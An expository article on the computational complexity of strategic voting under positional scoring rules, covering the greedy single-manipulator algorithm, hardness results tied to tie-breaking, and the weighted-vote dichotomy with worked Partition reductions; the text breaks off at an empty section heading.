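# The complexity of manipulating elections under arbitrary positional scoring rules

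## Scoring rules and the problem of manipulating them

A positional scoring rule is a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates, each place on the ballot carries a set number of points, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Under scoring rules, as under nearly every other voting method, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a ranking that differs from their real preferences. Social choice theorists call this manipulation, or strategic voting. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much computation a group of voters who know everybody else's ballots would need to work out ballots that make their chosen candidate win. The answer depends on the rule and on details of the problem, such as whether all votes count equally. Researchers have an answer for every scoring rule when votes carry different weights, but the answer for equal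 votes is still incomplete.

### Scoring vectors

With m candidates, a scoring vector is a list of points α1 ≥ α2 ≥ ... ≥ αm, where αi is what a ballot gives to the candidate in place i. A scoring rule is a family of such vectors, one for each number of candidates. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, list the familiar ones:

- plurality: (1, 0, ..., 0)
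- veto, or anti-plurality: (1, ..., 1, 0)
- k-approval: k ones followed by zeros
- Borda: (m−1, m−2, ..., 1, 0)
- the Formula One drivers' championship: (25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, ..., 0), with races in the role of voters

These vectors differ in how many distinct values, or score levels, they use. Plurality, veto and k-approval use two, while Borda uses m. The vectors also differ in their score gaps, the differences between neighbouring entries. Every gap in Borda is 1, while in Formula One the first is 7, the next two are 3, and the later ones are smaller. A rule's vector for ten candidates need not resemble its vector for nine, so researchers often restrict themselves to pure scoring rules, in which each vector is the previous one with a single entry inserted.

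Different vectors can define the same rule. If every entry of a vector is multiplied by a positive number γ and then increased by a constant δ, a candidate's total in an election with N ballots changes from T to γT + Nδ. This applies to every candidate, so their order stays the same. Some authors therefore give Borda points from m down to 1 and others from m−1 down to 0 without changing the rule. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016), in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, note that the converse also holds: two vectors produce the same winners in every election only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) are not, and two ballots are enough to show the difference. If one voter ranks a > b > c and another ranks c > b > a, the first vector gives a three-way tie at 2 points, while the second gives b 2 points and the others 3 each.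 Only the ratios between the score gaps affect who wins, so one can always set αm to zero.

### Why anyone looks to computation

*AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) illustrates the incentive to manipulate with an invented Borda election between three options, L, B and U. Of the 209 voters, 104 honestly rank L > B > U, 98 rank B > L > U and 7 rank U > B > L. Honest voting gives B 307 points, L 306 and U 14. If one L supporter moves B from second place to last, B loses a point and ties with L. If two do so, L wins. But B's supporters can do the same to L. If all the supporters of both L and B vote this way, U wins with 216 points, although 202 of the voters like U least.

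Choosing a better rule does not remove the problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any rule that always picks a single winner, allows every candidate to win under some set of ballots and does not simply follow one fixed voter. With three or more candidates and no restriction on voters' preferences, every such rule sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. Some ways around the theorem do not involve computation. For example, if all voters judge candidates by their position on one left-right line, no voter can gain by lying under a rule that picks the median voter's favourite. But as Brandt and colleagues point out, the designer of a rule cannot make voters' preferences fit this pattern.

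Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a rule open to manipulation in principle might still resist it in practice, because finding the right ballot takes too much computation even for a voter with perfect information. They exhibited such a rule, based on a tie-break from chess tournaments. They also found that a simple greedy algorithm lets a single voter manipulate many standard rules, and that algorithm works for every scoring rule. Any computational barrier to manipulating scoring rules must therefore come from the difficulty of coordinating several ballots.

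### The problem stated exactly

Unweighted coalitional manipulation is a yes-or-no problem, defined separately for each scoring rule. The input consists of the m candidates, the ballots of the non-manipulating voters, a preferred candidate p and the number n of manipulators. The answer is yes exactly when the manipulators can cast n ballots that make p a winner.

The problem's definition does not include the manipulators' own preferences. Brandt and colleagues concede that this makes "manipulation" a slightly loose word, since the ballots that make p win could be sincere. Voters who want the best outcome they can get, rather than one particular winner, can solve the problem once for each candidate.

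One convention is that the manipulators know all the other ballots, although real voters seldom do. Faliszewski and Procaccia justify it as the setting most favourable to manipulators, because if the computation is hard there, it should be hard in more realistic settings. This argument supports hardness results, but it gives much less support to results showing that manipulation is easy, since a fast algorithm that needs every ballot as input is of little use to voters who have only an opinion poll. A second convention is that p wins ties, though some papers require p to be the only winner. For a scoring vector of whole numbers, this stricter requirement means that each rival must finish at least one point behind p. For Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head contests, Brandt and colleagues report weighted cases in which whether the problem is easy or hard depends on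 which of the two requirements is used.

### Allowances

Every manipulator can safely rank p first. If a set of ballots makes p win, p still wins after being moved to the top of each ballot. The move cannot lower p's total, and the candidates p overtakes each drop one place, so their totals cannot rise.

This fixes p's final total in advance. Write s(c) for the points that candidate c has from the other voters. Then p finishes with s(p) + nα1, and a rival c stays level with p or below as long as the manipulators give c no more than

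A(c) = s(p) + nα1 − s(c).

This number is the allowance of c. Much of the literature calls it the "gap" of c, which is easily confused with a score gap. The manipulators succeed exactly when they can fill places 2 to m on their n ballots without giving any rival more points than its allowance. With αm set to zero, p cannot win if any rival's allowance is negative.

The problem is nontrivial because every ballot must award all its points. Each manipulator has to give the rivals α2 + ... + αm points in total, so giving one rival fewer means giving another more. The rivals' allowances must therefore add up to at least n(α2 + ... + αm). Even when they do, each ballot must give each of the scores α2, ..., αm to a different rival, and there may be no way to do this that keeps every rival within its allowance.

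*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example with four candidates under Borda, so the scoring vector is (3, 2, 1, 0). Two honest voters submit 3 > 1 > 2 > 4 and 2 > 3 > 1 > 4, which gives candidates 1 to 4 scores of 3, 4, 5 and 0. The manipulators want candidate 4 to win.

One manipulator is not enough, because candidate 4 would reach only 3 points and candidates 2 and 3 already have more. With two manipulators, candidate 4 reaches 6, and the allowances of candidates 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and 1. Each rival must receive its full allowance, because the allowances add up to 6 and the two ballots give the rivals 6 points in total (2 + 1 + 0 on each). Candidate 1 can get 3 points only as 2 + 1, and candidate 3 can get 1 only as 1 + 0, which leaves a 2 and a 0 for candidate 2. On the ballot where candidate 1 gets 2, candidate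 2 must therefore get 0 and candidate 3 must get 1. On the other ballot, candidate 1 gets 1, candidate 2 gets 2 and candidate 3 gets 0.

| Candidate | Points from honest ballots | Allowance | From 4 > 2 > 1 > 3 | From 4 > 1 > 3 > 2 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All four candidates tie, and the tie goes to candidate 4. The only other solution swaps the two manipulators' ballots.

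The manipulation would have failed if the first manipulator had taken the obvious approach of ranking the rivals from lowest current total to highest. That ballot, 4 > 1 > 2 > 3, brings all three rivals to 5 points. The second manipulator must then give 2 points to one of them, who beats candidate 4 by 7 points to 6. The manipulators therefore have to choose their ballots together, which becomes much more complicated with more candidates.

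### Variants of the problem

With one manipulator the problem is easy for every scoring rule, so the interesting cases have at least two. The difficulty also depends on whether the number of candidates is fixed. In the four-candidate example, only six ballots put candidate 4 first, and since it doesn't matter which manipulator submits which ballot, two manipulators have 21 combinations to try. Brandt and colleagues show more generally that for a fixed number of candidates, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the number of manipulators, so a computer can try them all. If the number of candidates can grow, exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. With 20 candidates, each manipulator has 19!, or about 1.2 × 10^17, ballots that put p first. As Hemaspaandra and Schnoor stress, the problem with equal votes can therefore be hard only when the number of candidates has no upper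 limit.

In weighted coalitional manipulation, each voter has a whole-number weight and counts as that many identical votes, as a shareholder does at a company meeting. The manipulators' total weight replaces n in the formula for the allowance. But a manipulator of weight 500 cannot split that weight between two rankings, and manipulators with different weights are not interchangeable, so the counting argument no longer works. Weighted problems can be hard with as few as three candidates. A hardness theorem for weighted votes therefore does not establish hardness for the same rule with equal votes.

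### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which is at most a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. These problems are conventionally considered tractable. The class NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of that size.

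Coalitional manipulation under a scoring rule is in NP if a computer can generate the scoring vector in polynomial time. The manipulators' ballots serve as the certificate, which can be checked by adding up each candidate's points.

A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y would also solve X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. To show that manipulation is NP-hard, one must reduce a problem already known to be NP-hard to manipulation. The reduction turns each instance of the known problem into an election, with the honest ballots chosen so that the manipulators can succeed exactly when the original instance has the answer "yes".

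A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open as of December 2026. Every hardness theorem about manipulation is conditional on P ≠ NP.

NP-completeness does not imply exponential running time, although Bartholdi and colleagues described intractable problems in those terms in 1989. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, in less than exponential time, though still far more than polynomial time. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm gives no new result for some other problems in NP, such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT makes the instances too large.

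The more serious limitation for elections is that NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but these may be rare or contrived. Faliszewski and Procaccia call the reliance on NP-hardness the most controversial part of the approach, and give the example of Partition, which asks whether a list of whole numbers contains a subset that adds up to half the total. Partition is NP-complete, yet an algorithm solves it quickly whenever the numbers are reasonably small. A polynomial-time algorithm for manipulation, by contrast, works on every election. So when voters know the other ballots, a proof that manipulation is easy is more conclusive than a proof that it is hard.

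## What Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved

In their 1989 paper, Bartholdi and colleagues studied unweighted coalitional manipulation with a single manipulator (n = 1). They showed that the greedy algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time for every scoring rule, and proved that the problem is NP-complete for the second-order Copeland rule.

### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm fills in the manipulator's ballot from top to bottom:

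1. Put p in first place.
2. For the next empty place, look for an unplaced candidate who could take it without finishing ahead of p. If there are several, pick any of them.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no candidate fits the next place, stop and report that no ballot makes p win.

Suppose four candidates compete under Borda, with the vector (3, 2, 1, 0), and the two voters other than the manipulator submit a > p > b > c and b > a > c > p. These ballots give a 5 points, b 4, p 2 and c 1. The manipulator puts p first, which raises p to 5. Second place is worth 2 points and would take a to 7 or b to 6, so c must go second. Third place is worth 1 point and would take a to 6 but b only to 5, so b goes third and a last. The ballot p > c > b > a therefore produces a three-way tie between p, a and b, which p wins under the usual convention.

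The algorithm never goes back to change an earlier choice, so a bad choice could leave it stuck even when some ballot would work. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that this cannot happen if the voting rule meets two conditions.

To state them, hold the other voters' ballots fixed and write S(P, i) for the score of candidate i when the manipulator submits ballot P. The conditions are:

- **Responsive:** a candidate with the highest score wins.
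- **Monotone:** if every candidate ranked below i on ballot P′ is also ranked below i on ballot P, then S(P′, i) ≤ S(P, i).

Monotonicity implies that moving a candidate up the ballot never lowers its score, and that the score depends only on which candidates are below it, not on their order. If the same candidates are below i on both ballots, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two scores are equal. Step 2 relies on this. When the algorithm tries a candidate in the next place, everyone above that place is already fixed and all the other remaining candidates will be below it, so the algorithm can calculate the candidate's score before completing the ballot. Conitzer and Walsh (2016), in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, call these the BTT conditions, after the initials of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, and include the requirement that the scores can be computed in polynomial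 time.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the algorithm gets stuck although some ballot P′ makes p win. Let U be the set of candidates it has not yet placed, and let u be the member of U that P′ ranks highest. Now put u in the next empty place and fill the rest of the ballot in any order, and call the result P. On P, the candidates below u are exactly the other members of U. All of them are below u on P′ as well, since u is the highest of them there. Three inequalities follow:

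- S(P, u) ≤ S(P′, u), by monotonicity.
- S(P′, u) ≤ S(P′, p), because p wins under P′ and the rule is responsive.
- S(P′, p) ≤ S(P, p), by monotonicity again, because P has p in first place.

Together they give S(P, u) ≤ S(P, p). So the algorithm could have put u in the next place without u finishing ahead of p, which means it was not stuck.

With m candidates, the algorithm fills at most m places and tries at most m candidates for each, so it calculates at most about m² scores.

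### Why every scoring rule qualifies

Scoring rules are responsive by definition, and they are also monotone. If the manipulator ranks k candidates below candidate i, then i is in place m − k and receives α_{m−k} points from the manipulator, in addition to the s(i) points it already has. Ranking more candidates below i puts it in a higher place, which gives it at least as many points because the entries of a scoring vector never increase from top to bottom.

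The argument uses nothing else about the vector, so the theorem applies whether the score gaps are equal, uneven or zero. Uneven gaps therefore cannot make manipulation hard for a voter acting alone. Bartholdi and colleagues name only two scoring rules, plurality and Borda, but Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon (2011) point out in *Ties Matter* that the algorithm works for every scoring rule.

For scoring rules, one can restate the algorithm in terms of allowances. The manipulator can put rival c in place i exactly when αi ≤ A(c), so it is enough to sort the rivals from the largest allowance to the smallest, assign them to places 2 to m in that order, and check each one. This works because any place that suits a rival with a small allowance also suits a rival with a larger one. With two manipulators, each rival receives the sum of two entries, so the order of the allowances no longer determines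 where each rival should go on each ballot. This is why the obvious approach failed in the earlier two-manipulator example.

Theorem 1 also applies to rules other than scoring rules. One is Copeland's rule, in which a candidate's score is the number of head-to-head contests it wins minus the number it loses. Another is maximin, in which the score is the number of voters who support the candidate in its worst head-to-head contest. The theorem also covers mixtures, and Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of a third of the Borda score plus a fifth of the Copeland score plus two sevenths of the maximin score.

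### Second-order Copeland

The paper proves that manipulation is hard under a rule that adds a step to Copeland's. A candidate's second-order score is the sum of the Copeland scores of the candidates it defeats, so beating a strong opponent adds more to the score than beating a weak one. At the time, the international and United States chess federations used this method or minor variants of it to break ties in tournaments. The winner is easy to compute, and the rule has several properties that social choice theorists look for, such as treating all voters alike and electing any candidate who beats every other one head to head.

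Second-order Copeland is not monotone. Suppose p has beaten x and lost to y, and the other voters are evenly divided between x and y. If the manipulator votes p > x > y, then x beats y, which raises x's Copeland score and therefore p's second-order score. If the manipulator votes p > y > x, then y beats x and p gains nothing. The two ballots give p different scores even though they rank the same candidates below p. Ranking p higher can also backfire, because if it earns p another head-to-head win, it also raises the second-order score of every rival who has beaten p.

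The manipulator can therefore no longer judge one place at a time. This shows that the greedy argument fails, but another fast algorithm might still exist. To show that the manipulator's problem is NP-complete, Bartholdi and colleagues reduce a restricted form of satisfiability to it. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The three literals in a clause use different variables, and each variable appears in exactly four clauses. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Satisfiability is NP-complete even with these restrictions.

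The reduction first builds a partly played tournament. The candidates are p, one candidate for each clause, two literal candidates for each variable X (X and not-X), and many extra candidates who adjust the scores. Each clause candidate has beaten the three literal candidates in its clause and lost to all the other literal candidates. The only undecided contests are between X and not-X for each variable.

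The extra candidates, about thirty for each clause, make the following true:

- p and the clause candidates are tied for first place on ordinary Copeland scores, and nobody else can catch them.
- p's second-order score does not depend on the undecided contests.
- Each clause candidate is currently 3 points behind p on second-order score.
- Nobody except a clause candidate can catch p on second-order score.

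When a literal candidate wins its remaining contest, every clause candidate who has beaten it gains one second-order point. A clause candidate therefore catches p only if all three of its literals win. If we count the literal that loses each contest as true, a clause candidate stays behind p exactly when at least one of its three literals is true, and so the clause is satisfied. So p can finish as the sole winner if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

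Bartholdi and colleagues then turn the tournament into an election. For any set of head-to-head results among N candidates, they construct N(N − 1) ballots that produce it, with every decided contest won by exactly 2 votes and every undecided contest tied. The manipulator's single ballot cannot reverse a margin of 2, but it breaks every tie. Because no candidate is in more than one tied contest, the manipulator can choose the winner of each tied contest independently. With v variables there are 2^v combinations of winners, and finding one that makes p win the election is as hard as solving the original satisfiability problem.

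This proves that making a chosen candidate win is hard. The paper also considers a voter who ranks all the candidates and wants to know whether lying would help. With a suitable fixed order for breaking ties, the manipulator's second choice wins if everyone votes sincerely, so the only better result is a win for p, the manipulator's first choice. Deciding whether a beneficial lie exists is therefore NP-complete too.

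Two years later, Bartholdi and Orlin proved that manipulation by a single voter is also NP-complete under the single transferable vote (STV). This rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice. Unlike second-order Copeland, STV is widely used in political elections. Conitzer and Walsh list more rules with the same property, including two that repeatedly eliminate candidates with low Borda scores. Borda itself is easy for a single voter to manipulate, so the hardness of those two rules comes from the rounds of elimination.

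### A mistaken attribution

The 1989 paper contains no hardness result for any scoring rule, but it sometimes gets credit for one. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) write in *The Geometry of Coalition Power* that the 1989 paper began the study of coalitional manipulation and established NP-hardness for "prominent positional rules such as Borda and STV". They later cite it for hardness results about "unrestricted positional rules".

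The 1989 paper considers one manipulator, not a coalition, and lists Borda among the rules that the greedy algorithm can manipulate. The hardness result for STV comes from the 1991 paper, and STV is not a positional scoring rule. Only in 2011 did Davies and colleagues prove that Borda with equally weighted votes is hard to manipulate, for two manipulators. The geometric results of Guo and colleagues do not depend on this history. But the 1989 paper cannot be used as evidence in explaining why some scoring rules are hard to manipulate, because its theorem shows that all of them are easy for one manipulator.

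Other recent papers describe it correctly. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) credits it with showing that a single manipulator can manipulate most prominent rules efficiently. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites it for the more general idea that manipulation is a real threat only when the required action is easy to compute.

A result can properly be called "Bartholdi-style" if it establishes whether the decision problem for a given voting rule and form of manipulation is NP-hard, and uses hardness as a measure of resistance. Later results about coalitions under Borda are Bartholdi-style because they apply the same measure to a different problem.

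Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of this measure. They compared voting with cryptography, where a code should be reliably hard to break and not merely hard in the worst case, and said that complexity theory could not yet guarantee this for elections. They accepted that few real elections might be hard to manipulate, and that good heuristics, if found, would make their result less useful in practice. Their main defence was that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has the same limitation, since it shows that some elections can be manipulated but not how many. Worst-case hardness is therefore a reasonable reply to the theorem, but it doesn't give an election organiser much reason to rely on it.

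### How tie-breaking can make the easy problem hard

The greedy algorithm assumes that p wins ties. Obraztsova and colleagues examined how much this assumption matters. If a fixed order of the candidates decides ties, the algorithm needs only a small change. It must keep every rival who comes before p in that order strictly behind p in score, but it can let later rivals tie with p.

Random tie-breaking is harder to analyze because the manipulator has to compare lotteries. For example, a ballot might replace a certain win for the manipulator's second choice with a tie between the first choice and the last. Obraztsova and colleagues therefore assign each candidate a numerical utility and seek the ballot with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the tied candidates. They prove that the manipulator can find this ballot in polynomial time for every scoring rule.

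Their algorithm starts by ranking the candidates from the lowest current score to the highest, which gives the lowest winning score the manipulator can achieve, T. Some optimal ballot always either makes one candidate the sole winner with more than T points or keeps the winning score at T. Candidates who can become sole winners are easy to identify. To find the best ballot that keeps the winning score at T, the algorithm goes through the remaining candidates from the most to the least valued and swaps them into the tie, where possible, as long as each one raises the average. By contrast, Obraztsova (2012) shows in *Essays on the Complexity of Voting Manipulation* that Copeland's rule becomes NP-hard to manipulate when officials break ties at random.

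Obraztsova and colleagues prove that manipulation by a single voter, which is otherwise easy under scoring rules, becomes NP-hard under Borda and many other scoring rules when the tie-breaking method can be any polynomial-time procedure. This holds even if the procedure is "simple", meaning that its choice depends only on which candidates are tied and not on the ballots.

The proof uses a tie-breaking procedure that includes a satisfiability check. For v variables, the election has one candidate for each possible clause of three literals and two for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". It also has p, a strong rival w and two extra candidates. With three variables this makes 20 + 6 + 4 = 30 candidates. In a tie, the procedure treats the tied clause candidates as a formula and the tied variable candidates as an assignment. If the tie includes p and exactly one candidate from each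 "true"/"false" pair, and the assignment satisfies the formula, p wins. Otherwise the winner is the tied candidate who comes first in a fixed order that puts p last.

Given a formula with q clauses, the proof then sets the scores from the other voters so that the manipulator has almost no freedom. The table shows these scores for Borda, where K is a large number that depends on m.

| Candidate | Points from the other voters | Place that brings the candidate level with p |
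|---|---|---|
| p | K + 1 | 1 |
| Either candidate for variable i | K + i + 1 | i + 1 |
| i-th clause of the formula | K + m − i | m − i |
| w | K + m | m |
| Any clause not in the formula | K | none |

The manipulator must put p first, which takes p to K + m points. Since w already has that many, w must go last. The first clause of the formula can receive at most 1 point, and last place is taken, so it must go directly above w. The second clause must go directly above the first, and so on. All q clauses of the formula therefore end up in the tie, and the other clauses cannot join it. The manipulator cannot influence which formula the procedure will check.

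The manipulator's only real choice is which candidate from each variable's pair to bring into the tie. Putting one of the two candidates for variable i in place i + 1 brings that candidate into the tie, and putting the other far enough down the ballot keeps it out. These choices amount to an assignment, and p wins exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. The manipulator therefore has to find a satisfying assignment, while officials breaking the tie only have to check one, which they can do quickly.

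Obraztsova extends the proof to every scoring rule whose vectors are strictly decreasing, end in 1 and 0, and have no entry larger than some fixed polynomial in m. With further changes, the proof also covers k-approval when k grows at least as fast as some fixed power of m. It does not extend to rules such as plurality, where only a fixed number of places score points. A simple procedure depends only on the set of tied candidates, and under these rules that set depends only on who occupies the few scoring places. The manipulator can therefore try every way of filling those places, which takes polynomial time. Obraztsova and colleagues state that this search also takes polynomial time when the number of scoring places grows like log m. But there are then roughly m^(log m) ways to fill them, which grows faster than any polynomial, so the argument works only when the number of scoring places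 is fixed.

Even plurality becomes hard to manipulate if the tie-breaking procedure can use the ballots. Obraztsova describes a procedure that takes a formula from the set of tied candidates and an assignment from the lower places on the manipulator's ballot, which don't affect plurality scores. In this example, all the hardness comes from the tie-breaking, since the manipulator can make p tie for first place by ranking p first.

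These procedures are artificial and no election is likely to use one, so the hardness results are weak evidence that scoring rules resist a single manipulator in practice. They do show that how easy a scoring rule is to manipulate depends on the tie-breaking method as well as the scoring vector. Copeland's rule is easy to manipulate when ties go to p, but Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulation becomes NP-complete when ties are broken by second-order scores, a method organisations have used. Obraztsova and colleagues left open which other natural tie-breaking rules make manipulation hard.

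## Weighted votes: a complete classification

Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005) proved in *Dichotomy for Voting Systems* that, for every fixed scoring vector (α1, α2, ..., αm), coalitional manipulation with weighted votes is in P if α2 = α3 = ... = αm and NP-complete otherwise. This is a dichotomy theorem, meaning that it shows every problem in a class is either in P or NP-complete and gives a rule for telling which.

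Manipulation is easy for very few vectors. If all m entries are equal, the candidates always tie. If α1 is larger and the other entries are equal, shifting and rescaling turns the vector into (1, 0, ..., 0), which is plurality. The manipulators then rank p first and check whether p wins, since the rest of their ballots makes no difference. Every vector for two candidates is also easy. With three or more candidates, the hard cases include Borda, veto, the Formula One points and k-approval for every k from 2 to m − 1. The problem is hard whenever a ballot can give different scores to candidates other than the voter's favourite, regardless of the size or spacing of the score gaps. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call this condition "diversity of dislike".

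The theorem applies to each number of candidates separately, but it extends to scoring rules whose vectors are computable in polynomial time. Such a rule is easy to manipulate only if its vector has the easy form for every m. A single exception makes manipulation NP-complete, because elections with that number of candidates are already hard. For example, a rule that used veto for three candidates and plurality for every other number would be NP-complete to manipulate.

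### Elections with few candidates

Bartholdi and colleagues' hardness proof for second-order Copeland needs the number of candidates to grow, but most real elections have only a few. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm asked whether manipulation could still be hard when the number of candidates is a small constant. They observed that it cannot be hard for a single manipulator or for a coalition whose votes all count equally. For the remaining case, coalitions with weighted votes, they proved that manipulating Borda is NP-complete with three candidates.

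Weighted voting occurs in politics as well as in companies. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra mention that every county in New York State outside New York City once used weighted voting in its government.

A year after the Borda result, Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm, in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, proved the same for veto. They also found how many candidates it takes to make manipulation hard under several other rules. Copeland's rule and maximin, for example, are easy to manipulate with three candidates and hard with four. The proofs for three candidates help explain what causes the hardness. If the manipulators can make p the sole winner under either rule, they can do it by all casting the same ballot. They therefore only have to try each ballot once, and only their total weight matters. Under Borda and veto, by contrast, they may have to split between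 two ballots, and their individual weights determine which splits are possible.

The same reasoning shows why it is easy to stop a candidate h from winning. For each other candidate x, the manipulators can check whether x finishes ahead of h when they all rank x first and h last. These ballots give x as many points as possible and h as few as possible, so if any set of ballots puts x ahead of h, this one does. Conitzer and Sandholm used this argument, which works for every scoring rule, to show that the manipulators need at most m − 1 checks, whatever their weights.

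In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang later extended the Borda and veto results to every three-candidate vector except plurality. They report that Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, and Procaccia and Rosenschein, each found this generalisation independently. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, work with "sensitive" vectors, in which the last entry is strictly lower than all the others. These are exactly the hard vectors for three candidates, but with four candidates they leave out some hard cases, such as 2-approval, (1, 1, 0, 0), which the theorem of Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra covers.

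### The reduction from Partition

The hardness proofs for scoring rules all start from Partition, here with a list of positive whole numbers k1, ..., kt that add up to 2K and a target of K. For Borda with three candidates, where the vector is (2, 1, 0), one can turn the list into an election like this:

- The candidates are p, a and b.
- One honest voter of weight K votes a > b > p, and another of weight K votes b > a > p.
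- There is one manipulator for each number on the list, and that number is the manipulator's weight.

The honest ballots give a and b 3K points each and p none. The manipulators all rank p first, which takes p to 4K, so a and b can each gain at most K points without overtaking p. Second place is worth one point per unit of weight, so the manipulators must give a and b 2K points in total, and each must receive exactly K. This is possible only if the manipulators who rank a second have a total weight of K, in which case their numbers solve the Partition instance. Conversely, given a solution, the manipulators whose numbers are in one half can rank a second and the others can rank b second, which gives each rival exactly K points.

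If the list is 3, 3, 2, then K = 4. The rivals start with 12 points each and p finishes with 16. The manipulators who rank a in second place can have a total weight of 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 or 8, but not 4. Even the most equal division, 5 and 3, brings one rival to 17 points, so p cannot win.

For the list 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, K is 6, the rivals start with 18 points and p finishes with 24. If the two manipulators of weight 3 rank a second and the three of weight 2 rank b second, all three candidates tie at 24 and p wins the tie. A greedy method fails to find this solution. If the manipulators vote from heaviest to lightest and each ranks the rival with fewer points second, the weights split 7 to 5 and one rival beats p by 25 to 24.

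Eight manipulators with one vote each could have manipulated the first election successfully, with four ranking a second and the other four ranking b second. Manipulators of weights 3, 3 and 2 have the same total weight but cannot divide it evenly. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2016) notes that weights are indivisible, unlike counts of identical votes.

This version of the reduction relies on p winning ties. Conitzer and Sandholm's original multiplies every manipulator's weight by 6 and gives each of the two honest rankings a weight of 6K − 1. Each rival then starts with 18K − 3 points, and p finishes with 24K. An equal division leaves both rivals on 24K − 3, and any other division takes one of them to at least 24K + 3. Since p never ties for first, the proof works whether or not a tie counts as a win. The general theorem also holds under both conventions.

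Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra found a technical mistake in the early proofs, which described the honest votes as 6K − 1 separate voters. A 30-digit number takes up one line of the input, but no polynomial-time procedure could write out that many ballots. The mistake can be corrected simply by using one honest voter with a large weight instead.

### From Borda to every other vector

The same idea works for any vector (α1, α2, 0) with α2 > 0. The manipulators get the weights (α1 + α2)k1, ..., (α1 + α2)kt, and each of the two honest voters gets the weight (2α1 − α2)K. The scores are then:

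- p finishes with 2α1(α1 + α2)K points.
- Each rival starts with (2α1 − α2)(α1 + α2)K points.
- The difference, which is each rival's allowance, is α2(α1 + α2)K.

The manipulators' total weight is 2(α1 + α2)K, and each unit of weight gives α2 points to the candidate ranked second. Each allowance therefore lets a candidate be ranked second by manipulators with at most half the total weight, so the manipulators again have to solve Partition.

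| Vector | Manipulators' weights | Weight of each honest voter | Final score of p | Starting score of a and b | Allowance of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (2, 1, 0) | 3ki | 3K | 12K | 9K | 3K |
| Veto (1, 1, 0) | 2ki | K | 4K | 2K | 2K |
| (10, 1, 0) | 11ki | 19K | 220K | 209K | 11K |

Dividing all the weights in the Borda row by 3 gives the earlier construction. The last vector is close to plurality, since second place is worth only a tenth of first, but manipulation under it is still hard. The problem stays hard as α2 shrinks, until α2 reaches zero. Second place then stops mattering, and all divisions of the manipulators are equally good.

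With more candidates, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra apply the same idea to the lowest place that still scores. After shifting the vector so that αm = 0, let q be the last place with a positive score. They choose the honest votes so that the manipulators can safely fill their ballots as follows:

- p goes first.
- Filler candidates, who have far fewer points than p, take places 2 to q − 1.
- Either a or b takes place q.
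- The other one goes below place q, together with the remaining candidates, none of whom can receive a single point without beating p.

These remaining candidates fill all but one of the zero-point positions, so at least one of a and b must receive αq points or more on every ballot. The honest votes set the allowances of a and b so that each can receive αq points from exactly half of the manipulators' weight.

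Four-candidate Borda, with the vector (3, 2, 1, 0), needs one filler candidate, d. Suppose that p wins ties and the manipulators have weights 4k1, ..., 4kt. Two honest voters, each of weight 5K, vote a > d > b > p and b > d > a > p, which gives a, b and d 20K points each. With only these votes, d would beat p by 36K points to 24K if every manipulator ranked p first and d second. Three more honest voters, each of weight 2K, prevent this by voting a > b > p > d, b > p > a > d and p > a > b > d, which adds 12K points to every candidate except d.

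Now p finishes with 36K, and the allowances are 16K for d and 4K each for a and b. The manipulators can put d second on every ballot, which uses exactly 16K. Each ballot has only one place worth nothing, so a and b must receive at least 8K points between them, which equals their combined allowance. The manipulators must therefore divide third place equally between a and b by weight, which is again the Partition problem.

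### What the weights contribute

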